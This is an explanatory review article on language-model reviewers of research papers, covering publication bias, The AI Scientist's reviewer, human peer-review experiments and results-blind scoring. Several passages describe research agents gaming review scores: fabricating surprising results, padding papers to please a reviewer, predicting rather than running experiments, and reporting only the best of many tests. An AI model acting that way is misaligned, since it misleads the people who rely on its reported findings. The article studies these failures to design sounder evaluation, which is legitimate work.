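# Results-blind scoring, adversarial critics, reviewer panels and code checks in the automated evaluation of research

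## Automated reviewers and publication bias

An automated reviewer is a language model that reads a scientific study and returns a score, a written review or both. Some of the demand for these reviewers comes from developers of research agents, which are AI systems that plan studies, run experiments and write them up with little human help. Research agents can produce papers faster than people can read them, so developers often have another model grade the papers.

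Human peer reviewers can favor a study because its result is positive, and automated reviewers may do the same. A positive result is a finding that the tested effect or improvement exists, while a null result means the study detected no such effect. A reviewer has a positive-result preference if it scores a study higher because the result is positive, with the question and method unchanged. Developers who select or train a research agent on that reviewer's scores will reward positive results whether or not they are true.

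### One paper through The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI and university partners in Oxford and Vancouver, carries out every stage of research from idea to review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described it in *Nature*. A longer version, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), includes the prompts and settings. The system works only on machine learning, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer.

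One of the system's papers began as a proposal to address a well-known failing of neural networks, which often cannot combine parts they know into new wholes. The idea was to add a term to the training objective that penalizes a network when its internal representations stray from a compositional pattern. Like all the system's proposals, it came with an abstract, a list of experiments and a short hypothesis, in this case that the extra term would help. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards ideas too close to existing work. The researchers then picked this proposal by hand from a pool of 25.

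Next the system wrote and ran code in four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablation studies, which alter or remove one component at a time to learn what it contributes. Each stage branches into many attempts, each consisting of a script and its output. This project's settings allowed 21 attempts in the first stage and 12 in each later stage, and each attempt could run for up to an hour. The system tries to repair code that crashes. A language model then chooses which working attempts to extend, partly based on their performance figures, so favourable experiments can gain an advantage before any paper is written.

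A model wrote the manuscript by filling in a conference template from the notes and plots, adding citations, and revising the draft after a second model commented on the figures. The researchers again chose by hand, keeping one of eight experimental runs and one of 24 write-ups, but they did not edit the text.

The last step is an automated review by o4-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI reasoning model. It receives the text extracted from the finished PDF, but no experiment logs, and does not search the literature. The prompt tells it to act as a reviewer for a prestigious machine-learning venue and includes the review guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The model returns scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and its own confidence, an overall score from 1 to 10, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision to accept or reject. It reviews the paper five times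 with the same prompt, so the reviews differ only through random sampling. The same model then acts as the area chair, the conference official who weighs the reviews, and merges the five into one. Yamada and colleagues withheld the logs to match the position of a human referee, but suggested that including them could make reviews richer.

Lu and colleagues compared the automated reviewer's decisions with the real ones at ICLR, another large conference. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing gives about 50%. The automated reviewer reached 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which are too recent to have been in its training data. The human benchmark, also 66%, comes from NeurIPS 2021, where the organizers sent about a tenth of submissions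 to two separate committees and compared the verdicts. The papers and the conference differ, and Yamada and colleagues say that the comparison is inexact.

The automated reviewer and a human committee had similar balanced accuracy but leaned toward opposite errors. The automated reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, and 52% in the 2025 set, while a human committee at NeurIPS accepted only 17% of the papers that a parallel committee had rejected. The automated reviewer rejected 17% of accepted papers, and the human committee rejected 52%. Much of this difference depends on the threshold for acceptance. In a smaller test, adding an instruction to reject when uncertain cut wrongful acceptances from 45% to 18% and raised wrongful rejections from 15% to 41%, while balanced accuracy barely changed.

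A more basic limit of this kind of validation is that it measures agreement with human reviewers' decisions, so it cannot expose a preference that those reviewers share. If conference referees favour positive results, an automated reviewer with the same preference will agree with them more often and therefore appear more accurate.

The paper on compositional training reported a negative result, as its extra term did not produce the hoped-for improvement. The researchers submitted it with two others to an ICLR 2025 workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites negative results and accepted 70% of submissions. Human reviewers scored it 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The automated reviewer placed all three papers below the bar for a main conference, but with a prompt recalibrated for workshops, it placed only this one above the bar. Both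 kinds of reviewer therefore passed a paper with a negative result, but the venue had asked for such papers, and its chances elsewhere are much harder to guess.

### Reporting, selecting and training

A review score can serve three purposes, and a small bias does different amounts of damage in each.

Developers can use an automated reviewer to report the quality of their systems' papers. Lu and colleagues plotted average scores against the release date of the underlying language model and found that newer models produced better-rated papers. A preference for positive results raises such averages somewhat, but it doesn't distort comparisons between systems that report positive results equally often. If newer models report positive results more often, part of the upward trend could come from this preference.

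Developers can also use an automated reviewer to choose which papers to keep. Suppose that half of an agent's papers report positive results and half report null results, and that all are equally good. Scores in each half follow the same bell curve, except that the positive papers score 0.4 standard deviations higher. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread.) This bias raises the overall average by only 0.2 standard deviations. But if the developers keep only the top tenth of papers, about 67% of those will be positive, and if they keep the top hundredth, about 75% will be. The same bias therefore has a larger effect on which papers are kept when selection is stricter. Lu and colleagues instead filtered their workshop submissions by hand, based on fit to the topic, working code and correct formatting.

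The third use is training, where the score becomes a reward. The effect compounds as the agent's behavior shifts toward whatever earned more reward. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of drift among authors and reviewers who adapt to each other. In the model, the share *x* of authors who write mainly to get accepted changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)*D*, where *D* is the extra payoff from that strategy. If *D* is positive and constant, the odds *x*/(1 − *x*) grow as e^(*Dt*), where *t* is time.

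The same equation roughly describes an agent in training if *x* is the share of its papers that claim a positive result. With *D* = 0.1 per round and even starting odds, the odds of a positive claim reach about 148 to 1 after 50 rounds. A smaller bias moves the odds in the same direction more slowly, unless another part of the reward counteracts it, such as a penalty for claims that fail a check.

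In the full model, *D* grows as more reviewers rely on superficial signals of merit, and more reviewers do so as papers written for acceptance add to their workload. Under some conditions, the community can settle into either of two stable states: careful review with exploratory research, or superficial review with papers built to pass it. Liu and colleagues chose illustrative values and present the model as a warning about a mechanism, so it isn't evidence of how fast any real system drifts.

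Some evidence suggests that authors can exploit feedback from automated reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, cites controlled studies in which repeated feedback from an automated evaluator steered manuscripts toward more favourable assessments. Training an agent on such feedback would change the agent rather than the text, but it would also optimise for the score.

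### Publication bias in human review

Publication bias is the tendency for studies to be published or not because of their results. Button, Bal and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, describe an excess of positive results, often from small or otherwise limited studies, and a conspicuous lack of null findings from studies of similar quality. Reviewers are only part of the cause, since authors often seem to abandon null results before submitting them. Social scientists at Stanford found that a null result made an experiment 40 percentage points less likely to be published and 60 points less likely to be written up at all.

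Journals may contain an excess of positive results because reviewers favor them, because researchers pursued the most promising leads, or because studies with null results were smaller or worse. To separate these explanations, experimenters give reviewers two versions of the same study that differ only in the result. The average difference in score between the versions is the result gap.

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, ran what he believed to be the first controlled experiment of this kind. He sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a journal devoted to behaviourist psychology and got 67 reviews back. The manuscript described a fictitious experiment in which preschool children received toys for solving puzzles, and it asked whether their interest would last once the rewards stopped. Behaviourists generally thought it would, while their critics held that rewards undermine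 interest. Every version of the manuscript had the same introduction and methods. One group of referees saw data that favoured rewards. A second group saw the same numbers, but Mahoney had swapped the labels on two curves so that the data counted against rewards. Another group saw no results and was told they would follow later. Referees gave their ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Version of the manuscript | Methodology | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Referees who noticed an error |
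|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour rewards | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results count against rewards | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results shown | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |

The error was an accidental typo that had eight children divided evenly into groups of three, which is impossible. Most referees who disliked the findings caught it, and most who liked them did not. Referees whose manuscripts had no results had one clue to the mistake, while the others had a second in a table that listed twelve children. Two more groups of referees read ambiguous data with a discussion arguing for one side or the other, and they mostly recommended rejection whichever side it took.

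Mahoney varied whether the results agreed with the referees' presumed views, so the experiment is evidence of confirmation preference, the habit of scoring a study higher because its result fits what the reviewer already believes. Some of the evidence is weak. Each group had only about a dozen referees, and on methodology the planned comparison between the two versions was significant but the differences across all five groups were not. The referees also barely agreed with one another. Their agreement on methodology was 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though they had predicted 0.69.

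Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues ran a larger test in medicine, summarized in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest for science editors. They invented a trial of antibiotics in orthopaedic surgery in which all patients got a dose before the operation and half got another 24 hours of treatment afterwards. One version of the manuscript reported an advantage for one regimen, and the other reported no difference. Surgeons were still debating the question, so either result would have been useful to them. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the team planted the same five errors in the same places in both versions, and the reviewers had agreed beforehand that they might receive a test manuscript during the year.

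Of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, 210 returned reviews. They recommended publication for 97.3% of the positive manuscripts and 80.0% of the no-difference ones. They found an average of 0.85 planted errors per reviewer in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive version. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although it was identical in both. In figures Science News reported from an earlier conference talk, the gap in recommendation rates was wider at one journal (98% against 71%) than at the other (97% against 90%, not statistically significant).

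The error counts suggest that a paper's result can change how closely a referee reads it. Reviewers missed most of the errors in both versions, but they caught roughly half as many when the finding was positive. An automated reviewer with the same bias would give a null study a lower score and could justify it by citing real flaws that were also in the positive version. Someone who read only that review would not be able to detect the bias.

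Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, investigated where the preference comes from. They showed each of 480 economists four short descriptions of studies, varying the estimated effect but not the sample size or the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. In one description, an $8,000 grant to low-income students raised the share who finished a bachelor's degree by either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9 in both cases. Only the larger estimate is statistically significant, though the two are equally precise.

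The economists thought a null result made publication 14.1 percentage points less likely, a relative drop of about a quarter. They rated studies with null results 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality, close to the 0.4 in the worked example of selection, and 0.32 lower in importance. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as doctoral students did.

The penalty for null results did not shrink when experts had forecast no effect. This counts against one defence of the lower quality rating, that a study may well have been badly done if it misses an effect readers had good reason to expect. When experts had forecast a large effect, a null result lowered the perceived chance of publication by a further 6.3 points. In a follow-up with 95 graduate students and early-career economists, participants also judged null results to be 1.27 standard deviations less precisely estimated,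 even though the description gave them the precision. Chopra and colleagues take this as a sign that faulty statistical reasoning explains at least part of the penalty. However, their main outcome is what economists expect journals to do, and only 3.4% of those invited took part.

Other studies found a smaller effect or no clear one. *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, a blog post by Neuroskeptic, describes a test by Elson, Huff and Utz in which 127 reviewers for a psychology conference rated an invented abstract. The version with a significant result scored about one point higher out of ten, and the experimenters doubted that this would have noticeably changed acceptance rates. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real submissions to the medical journal JAMA and found no statistically significant difference in publication rates between positive and negative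 results. After adjustment for study quality and other characteristics, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible with either no preference or a fairly large one.

The preference in human reviewers thus looks real, but its size depends on the field, the venue and how much else there is to judge. Language models are worth testing for the same preference because they learn from text that people wrote and, in the case of The AI Scientist's reviewer, are trusted because their decisions match people's. A gap as small as the one at the psychology conference might do little harm in a single round of human review but much more if an agent is trained on thousands of scores.

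Developers can use four countermeasures. In results-blind scoring, the reviewer grades the question, design and analysis plan while the outcome is hidden or does not yet exist, much as Button and colleagues proposed for human referees in a pilot at the journal *BMC Psychology*. A critic is a model instructed or trained to find flaws in a piece of work. A panel combines the scores or findings of several automated reviewers. An execution check re-runs a study's code or traces a reported number back to the file that produced it.

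## When a preference for certain results is a bias

The result gap, used above for human referees, can also be measured for automated reviewers. Let *m* stand for everything about a study except its outcome: the question, the design, the sample size, the precision of the measurements and the analysis. The gap is then

E[score | *m*, positive] − E[score | *m*, null]

Here E means the average over many reviews, and the words after the bar describe the version the reviewer reads. If the gap is zero, the study gets the same average score whatever its result. Experimenters usually average over many studies as well, since a reviewer's gap may be large on one topic and zero on another.

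Confirmation preference has a matching measure, which compares results that agree with the reviewer's expectations and results that do not:

E[score | *m*, expected] − E[score | *m*, unexpected]

In Mahoney's experiment, this difference was 1.4 points on the 0-to-6 scale for referees' recommendations. A negative difference would mean that reviewers prefer surprises.

The precision of the study belongs in *m*. A reviewer may reasonably give a low score to a null result from a very small study, because it leaves open whether an effect exists, but should then also give the same study a low score when its result is positive. Experimenters can avoid the problem by keeping the precision the same in both versions, as Chopra and colleagues did.

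A practical difficulty is that automated reviewers give the same text different scores on different runs. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review each of ten papers ten times. On a scale from 1 to 10, the standard deviation of scores for the same paper was 0.48 for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 reviews of each version give a standard error of about 0.07 for the gap between their average scores, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.2. A model as variable as Gemini 3.5 Flash would need more than 600 reviews of each version to reach the same precision.

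### One study with four possible outcomes

Reviewers can favor positive results, results that confirm expectations, surprising results or confident prose, and these preferences are easy to confuse. Suppose researchers test whether a tutoring program raises pupils' scores on a 100-point exam. Earlier work leads most readers to expect a gain of about 3 points. The study has a standard error of 2 points, so an estimate must be at least about 4 points from zero to be statistically significant.

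| Estimated gain | Type of result | Close to expectations? | Who would score it higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Null | Yes | A reviewer who likes confirming results |
| +5 | Positive | Yes | A reviewer who likes positive or confirming results |
| −3 | Null | No | A reviewer who likes surprising results |
| +10 | Positive | No | A reviewer who likes positive or surprising results |

The +3 outcome matches readers' expectations exactly, but it is a null result because the study was too small to detect a gain of that size reliably. The −3 outcome is also a null result, because chance could easily produce it if tutoring had no effect, but it makes the expected gain look doubtful.

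An experiment needs all four outcomes to tell these preferences apart. Suppose a reviewer scores them 5, 5, 5 and 7, in the order of the table. On average, it scores positive results one point above null results and surprising results one point above expected ones, but both differences come entirely from the +10 outcome. Comparing only +3 with +5 would show no gap, and comparing only +3 with +10 would show a gap of 2 points.

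Positive results are often also confirming ones, because researchers tend to test effects they expect to find. A reviewer who marks down an unexpected null result could be reacting to the lack of an effect or to the conflict with expectations. The orthopaedic trial avoided this problem by using a question on which surgeons disagreed.

A reviewer that penalizes cautious prose can appear biased against null results. Authors can describe any of the four outcomes boldly or cautiously, writing that tutoring raises exam scores or that the data suggest it may. But failing to detect an effect does not prove that none exists, so careful authors qualify what they write about null results. A reviewer that penalizes qualifications will therefore tend to give null results lower scores, even if the results themselves do not affect its scoring. To rule this out, an experimenter would write each of the four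 outcomes in both styles and compare all eight versions.

### Three tests for a reviewer

A reviewer that gives every paper a 5 has a result gap of zero but is useless. A good design must also give sound studies higher scores than unsound ones. Researchers can measure this in much the same way as the result gap, by planting a flaw in a study and leaving the result unchanged.

Suppose a positive result adds *G* points to a study's score and sound methods add *D* points. An unsound study with a positive result outscores a sound study with a null result whenever *G* is larger than *D*. If *G* is 0.4, the preference does limited harm when *D* is 3. But when *D* is 0.3, an agent trained on the scores scores higher by getting a positive result than by using sound methods.

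Real automated reviewers can come close to the one that always gives a 5. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for automated reviewers, compared reviews of accepted and rejected papers on several measures. Human critiques differed clearly between the two groups, but critiques from five automated systems hardly did. Only one system showed a statistically significant difference on any measure, and that difference was 0.011. Acceptance is a rough stand-in for soundness, and the benchmark measured the content of reviews, not their scores. Even so, this kind of consistency would be a poor reason to trust a reviewer.

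General leniency is different from a preference for certain results. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that language models gave higher ratings than human reviewers did. Phrases like "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. Leniency that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the result gap, but it can hide a preference if experimenters look only at accept-or-reject decisions. In the experiments by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Gemma 3 clearly preferred one writing style, but its average scores were so far above the acceptance threshold that the style changed the decision for only 0.2% of papers.

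The third test is resistance to gaming. A reviewer may have no result gap and tell good papers from bad when the authors never saw its scores, but still fail once an agent trains on those scores. If it rewards a paragraph about statistical power, for instance, the agent will learn to include one even when the sample is far too small. Developers can check for this by letting an agent optimize against the reviewer and then having someone else judge whether the research improved along with the score.

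These tests apply to each of the four countermeasures, and a design can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a reviewer that never sees the results has no result gap, but it cannot notice a flaw that shows up only in the results.

### Evidence on language models

No published experiment appears to have changed only the results of a substantial set of studies and then measured how an automated reviewer's scores changed, so the size of the result gap in current models is unknown. The closest test is a single pair of abstracts in *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023). Both described an experiment on whether coffee changes how fast people walk. One had 342 participants and a p-value of 0.05001, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the other had 212 participants and a p-value of 0.04999, just below it. When asked to choose one for a conference, OpenAI's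 GPT-4 chose the smaller study with the significant result in all three attempts. In one response it wrote that the p-values were very close and that the larger study might have more statistical power, but it still chose the smaller one.

This striking answer is weak evidence about reviewers in general. It comes from one pair of abstracts and a model from 2023, and the sample size changed along with the result. The prompt also included an instruction to accept the paper with the stronger results, which may have led GPT-4 to treat significance as the deciding factor. In another pair, neither coffee study found a significant effect. One abstract reported no evidence of an effect, while the other claimed definite proof that there was none. GPT-4 correctly chose the more careful abstract every time, although that abstract also had the advantage of describing a preregistered study.

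Other evidence is indirect. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how cautious writing affects the scores AI models give to papers. They took 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, 25 each from rejected papers, posters, spotlights and oral presentations. They rewrote the main claims in cautious, neutral and bold versions, and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score each version from 0 to 10. Cautious wording lowered the average score by 0.52 points with Gemini 2.5 and by 0.26 with GPT 5.1. Neutral wording made no significant difference.

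Wang and colleagues conclude that the models penalize caution but do not reward confidence. Their figures support the second claim more clearly than the first. Bold wording also lowered scores, by 0.10 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.24 with GPT 5.1. GPT 5.1 penalized boldness and caution almost equally, so it may have been penalizing any change to the original wording. Only Gemini 2.5 penalized caution much more heavily than boldness.

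The larger experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues adds to the evidence that hedging lowers scores. They took 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each. All six reviewers scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, by a factor of between 1.3 and 7. The ratio was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. For 21% of papers, it accepted only the confident version.

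Most of the difference comes from lower scores for the cautious versions. All six reviewers scored them significantly below the original papers, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. They also scored slightly lower than the confident versions on an automatic measure of factual consistency with the originals. Part of the penalty may therefore be reasonable, since a heavily hedged paper claims less. But if authors hedge null results more than positive ones, the penalty would produce a gap in scores between the two in ordinary use.

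*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with 100 human-written papers and a set of machine-written papers on the same topics. The automated reviewers gave the machine-written papers an average score of 6.21 and accepted 78% of them, compared with 5.94 and 49% for the human papers. The agent that wrote the machine papers had predicted its results instead of running experiments, to save time and cost. When human annotators compared the 15 pairs with the widest differences in score, they chose the human paper in 57% of cases and the machine-written one in 33%.

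An agent could then revise the rejected papers for resubmission. After five revisions, the reviewers still rejected 5% of the human-written papers. The low-scoring human-written papers dealt disproportionately with bias, risk, attacks and limitations. Human-written papers with more negative keywords in the abstract tended to score lower, which Li and colleagues describe as an aversion to critical statements. Among machine-written papers, those with more negative keywords tended to score higher.

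These are correlations, and the papers differed in many ways besides their keywords. The correlations also concern topics, not outcomes. For example, a paper about a successful attack on a language model has a critical subject but a positive result. The simulation shows that automated reviewers will give high scores to plausible results that nobody measured, but it doesn't show that they prefer a positive result to a null one.

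There is even less evidence about confirmation preference. Wang and colleagues gave the reviewers summaries that described a paper's field as either flourishing or stagnant. The favorable summary raised Gemini 2.5's scores by 0.16 points, and the unfavorable one lowered GPT 5.1's by 0.31. The other two changes were not significant. A description of the field can therefore affect a reviewer's scores, but the experiment did not vary whether a paper's findings agreed with that description.

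Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that language models learn about science from a literature that leaves out most failures. In a sample of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, the share with positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6%. In a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve fluid equations, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

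A model that learned from such papers might expect most experiments to succeed. Lee proposes to test this by giving models the plans of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. Lee had not run the experiment, and says the link to peer review is also untested.

Even if models do tend to predict success, they do not necessarily give null results lower scores. The effect on the score would depend on whether the model rates unexpected results higher or lower. The missing failures may do more to hurt performance on the second test, telling sound work from unsound. Lee distinguishes experiments that failed because the method was flawed, sound experiments that found no effect, and experiments where it is unclear which of the two happened. A model trained on few examples of any of these has had little chance to learn the difference.

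### The argument for letting results count

Some economists argue that a good evaluator should care about results. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, ask which studies a journal should publish if its aim is to help the public make better decisions. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. People use studies to choose actions, such as a tax rate or whether to run a job-training program. A study is valuable to the extent that it improves those choices.
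2. Attention is scarce. Leading economics journals accept fewer than 6% of submissions, and each paper that readers notice takes attention away from others.
3. A finding that leaves the reader's choice unchanged has a cost in attention and no benefit.
4. Among equally precise studies, results further from what readers expected change beliefs more, and so change choices more.

They conclude that journals should publish results that change beliefs enough to justify the cost. A journal that did this would have a result gap on purpose, but the gap would not necessarily favor positive results.

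The tutoring study can illustrate this. Suppose a ministry pays schools a subsidy for tutoring, and the ideal subsidy is proportional to the true gain in exam scores. The harm from a wrong subsidy grows with the square of the error. Readers expect a gain of *μ* = 3 points, and their uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of *σ* = 2. The study produces an estimate *X* with a standard error of *S* = 2. If readers' uncertainty follows a bell curve, their new expectation after reading the study is

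(*σ*²*X* + *S*²*μ*) / (*σ*² + *S*²)

With these numbers, the new expectation lies halfway between 3 and the estimate. The value of the finding is the square of the distance the expectation moves.

| Estimated gain | Type of result | New expectation | Value of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Null | 3 | 0 |
| +5 | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| −3 | Null | 0 | 9 |
| +10 | Positive | 6.5 | 12.25 |

The surprising null result is worth nine times as much as the expected positive one. If publishing a study takes 4 units of attention, the journal should publish the −3 and +10 outcomes and reject the other two. In general, if publishing takes *c* units, the journal should publish when the estimate is at least (1 + *S*²/*σ*²)√*c* away from *μ*, which is 4 points in the example. The rule measures distance from what readers expected, not from zero as an ordinary significance test does.

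Frankel and Kasy also say that journals should not publish null results, by which they mean results that leave the reader's action unchanged. In the example, their advice rules out publishing the +3 outcome but not the −3 outcome, although both are null results in the usual sense.

Whether a surprising estimate is worth publishing also depends on how confident readers were in their expectation. If they were more confident, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, an estimate would have to be 10 points from their expectation to be worth publishing, and none of the four outcomes would qualify. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Publishing the most valuable findings* (2022), Frankel defended highlighting surprising studies when a gatekeeper must decide where to direct attention. The article adds that a result needs stronger justification if it contradicts a well-supported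 consensus.

#### Yes-or-no decisions

The rule changes when readers face a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the ministry must either fund tutoring everywhere or not at all, and the program is worth its cost if it raises scores by more than 5 points. Readers expect a gain of only 3, so without new evidence the ministry will not fund it. Of the four outcomes, only +10 changes that decision. If the program is cheaper and needs a gain of only 2 points, the ministry will fund it by default. Then only the null result, −3, changes the decision, so it is the only finding worth publishing.

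The case for favoring positive results therefore depends on what readers would do without the study. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) includes a simple model in which policymakers adopt a treatment only after seeing favorable published evidence. In that model, journals should publish estimates that are positive and large enough, which looks much like ordinary publication bias. The model suits treatments that nobody uses yet. If a treatment is already widely used, evidence that it does not work may be more useful than evidence that it does.

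*On Statistical Non-Significance* (Abadie, 2018) shows that a statistically nonsignificant result can change beliefs more than a significant one, and argues that this happens in common research settings. This fits Frankel and Kasy's argument, since readers who confidently expected an effect learn a lot when a precise study doesn't find it.

*The Certainty Bound* (2026) uses a different standard. It considers a field in which 10% of tested hypotheses are true, studies detect 35% of real effects, and 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out significant. There, a null result is correct 93% of the time and a significant result only 44% of the time. The paper therefore calls null results more informative, but this shows only that they are more reliable, not that they are more useful. Before a study, readers already think the hypothesis is 90% likely to be false, and a null result raises that to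 93%. A significant result raises the chance that the hypothesis is true from 10% to 44%, so it changes beliefs much more, even though it is more often wrong.

#### Limits of the argument

The third premise, that a finding which changes no decision has no benefit, fails when more studies will follow. Frankel and Kasy extend their model to two periods and find that a confirming result then has some value, because it stops readers from overreacting to a later, noisy study. This value is larger when the confirming study is precise. In the tutoring example, suppose the ministry sets the subsidy twice, gives both decisions equal weight, and sees another study with a standard error of 2 before the second decision. Publishing the +3 outcome is then worth about 0.08 units, or about 0.27 if the first study had a standard error of 1. Both values are far below the publication cost of 4, so with numbers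 like these, the benefit would rarely determine whether to publish.

Selecting surprising results also distorts what readers see. Suppose readers expect tutoring to produce a gain of 3 points, and they are exactly right. If journals publish only estimates at least 4 points away from that figure, they will publish about 5% of studies. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 3.92 points on either side of the estimate, so none of the published intervals will contain the true value. Frankel and Kasy accept this distortion, and describe a trade-off between findings that are useful for decisions and statistics that readers can take at face value. To keep ordinary statistics valid, a journal must select studies by their precision and ignore their estimates.

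Finally, the main model assumes that researchers report what they find, whereas *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) lets them manipulate their findings. The best rule in that model also publishes some unsurprising results, which makes manipulation less rewarding. It does not eliminate manipulation, and by design it accepts some biased studies near the threshold for publication.

### Separate scores for method and finding

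A reviewer can respond to this argument by scoring the method and the value of the finding separately, so that results don't affect its judgment of the research. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* (Kasy, 2021) makes the related point that valid statistics and useful findings call for conflicting rules about what journals should publish. One reform Kasy considers is a publication system whose parts serve different functions.

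In the tutoring example, the expected value of the study before anyone sees the data is *σ*⁴/(*σ*² + *S*²), or 2 units. Halving the standard error would raise it to 3.2. This expected value can serve as a simple method score because it does not depend on the outcome, and it is higher when the study is more precise and readers are less sure of the answer. The finding score does depend on the outcome. It is the value in the table above, which ranges from 0 to 12.25.

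The finding score may be more useful to a reader with little time, but the method score has a clear advantage for training a research agent. An honest agent can choose its question and design but not its outcome. If readers' expectations are accurate, its finding scores will average out to the method score over many studies. Adding the finding score would then make the reward noisier without giving the agent any more reason to design good studies. A dishonest agent, however, could raise its finding score from 0 to 12.25 by reporting a gain of 10 points when it had found 3. Rewarding surprise would therefore give it a reason to invent results, as rewarding positive results does.

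One argument for keeping a finding score in some form is that an agent may know more than its readers. Suppose it correctly suspects that a widely accepted result is false. Readers who are confident in that result see little point in testing it again. A method score based on their expectations will therefore be low, but the agent would get a high finding score once the test result came in. This argument holds only if there is a separate check that the finding is real.

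Results can also be evidence about the method. If the tutoring study reported a gain of 60 points, a reviewer should suspect a mistake in the data or the code and lower the method score. Frankel and Kasy also discuss the possibility that a study's findings may indicate the quality of its design. A result gap is clearly a bias when the score is meant to measure the method and the result does not suggest a hidden flaw.

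A reviewer asked for two scores may still let one influence the other. The referees in the orthopaedic trial scored the methods section separately, and the result still influenced that score. The surest way to prevent this is to have the method scored by a reviewer that has not seen the result.

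## Scoring a study before its results are known

Journals have tried two forms of results-blind scoring with human referees, registered reports and results-stripped review. AI developers have tried a third, in which they reward a model for writing a research plan that nobody carries out.

### How the three designs work

In a registered report, researchers submit their plan before they collect any data. *Decisions, decisions* describes the steps. Referees first read a "stage 1" manuscript containing the hypotheses and methods. They judge whether the hypotheses are well founded and whether the experiments are large enough and well enough controlled to test them. If they approve, the journal accepts the paper in principle, whatever the results. The researchers may begin collecting data only after this acceptance. They later submit a "stage 2" manuscript with the results and a discussion.

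At stage 2, referees check that the authors followed the plan and that the results justify the conclusions. They also look at any quality checks the plan specified, such as a positive control, a measurement that should show an effect if the experiment is working. Referees can therefore use some results to judge the method, but the main finding doesn't influence their decision. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, authors can make only minor changes to an accepted plan, with the editor's approval, but they can add exploratory analyses freely.

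In results-stripped review, the study is usually finished, and its authors remove the results and discussion before referees read the paper. *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) describes a special issue of the journal *Comparative Political Studies* that accepted such papers alongside plans for new studies. Researchers submitting finished work had to show that their results were not posted where a referee could find them. The editors made their decisions without seeing any results, then checked that each final paper reported the tests described in its original submission. Referees cannot improve the design of a finished study, and its authors can see the results before deciding whether to submit it.

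A research plan can be rewarded without running the experiment it proposes. One model reads a research goal and writes a plan, a second model grades the plan, and training makes high-scoring plans more likely.

| Design | What the reviewer sees | When the reviewer fixes the score | What can still change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered report | Question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan | Before data collection | Departures from the plan, failed quality checks, unjustified conclusions |
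| Results-stripped review | A finished paper without its results and discussion | After the study, but before seeing the results | Reported tests that differ from those described |
| Reward for a plan | The plan alone | As soon as the plan is written | Nothing |

Some of these designs include preregistration, which puts a time-stamped plan on record. Preregistration alone does not make scoring results-blind, because reviewers usually see the results too and can still prefer positive ones.

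### What an agent gains by searching

Suppose an automated reviewer scores finished papers by this rule:

score = quality + 2 points if the result is positive

A research agent is studying a treatment that has no real effect. A single test at the usual 5% threshold comes out positive 5% of the time, so the average bonus is 0.1 points. If the agent runs ten independent tests and reports only the best one, the chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the average bonus is 0.8 points. Searching therefore gains the agent 0.7 points on average without improving the research. (Ten tests on the same data usually overlap, so the gain would be smaller.)

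If the reviewer fixes the score before the agent runs any tests, the agent can't raise the score by searching for a favorable result. It could still run ten tests, but it would have no reason to hide nine of them.

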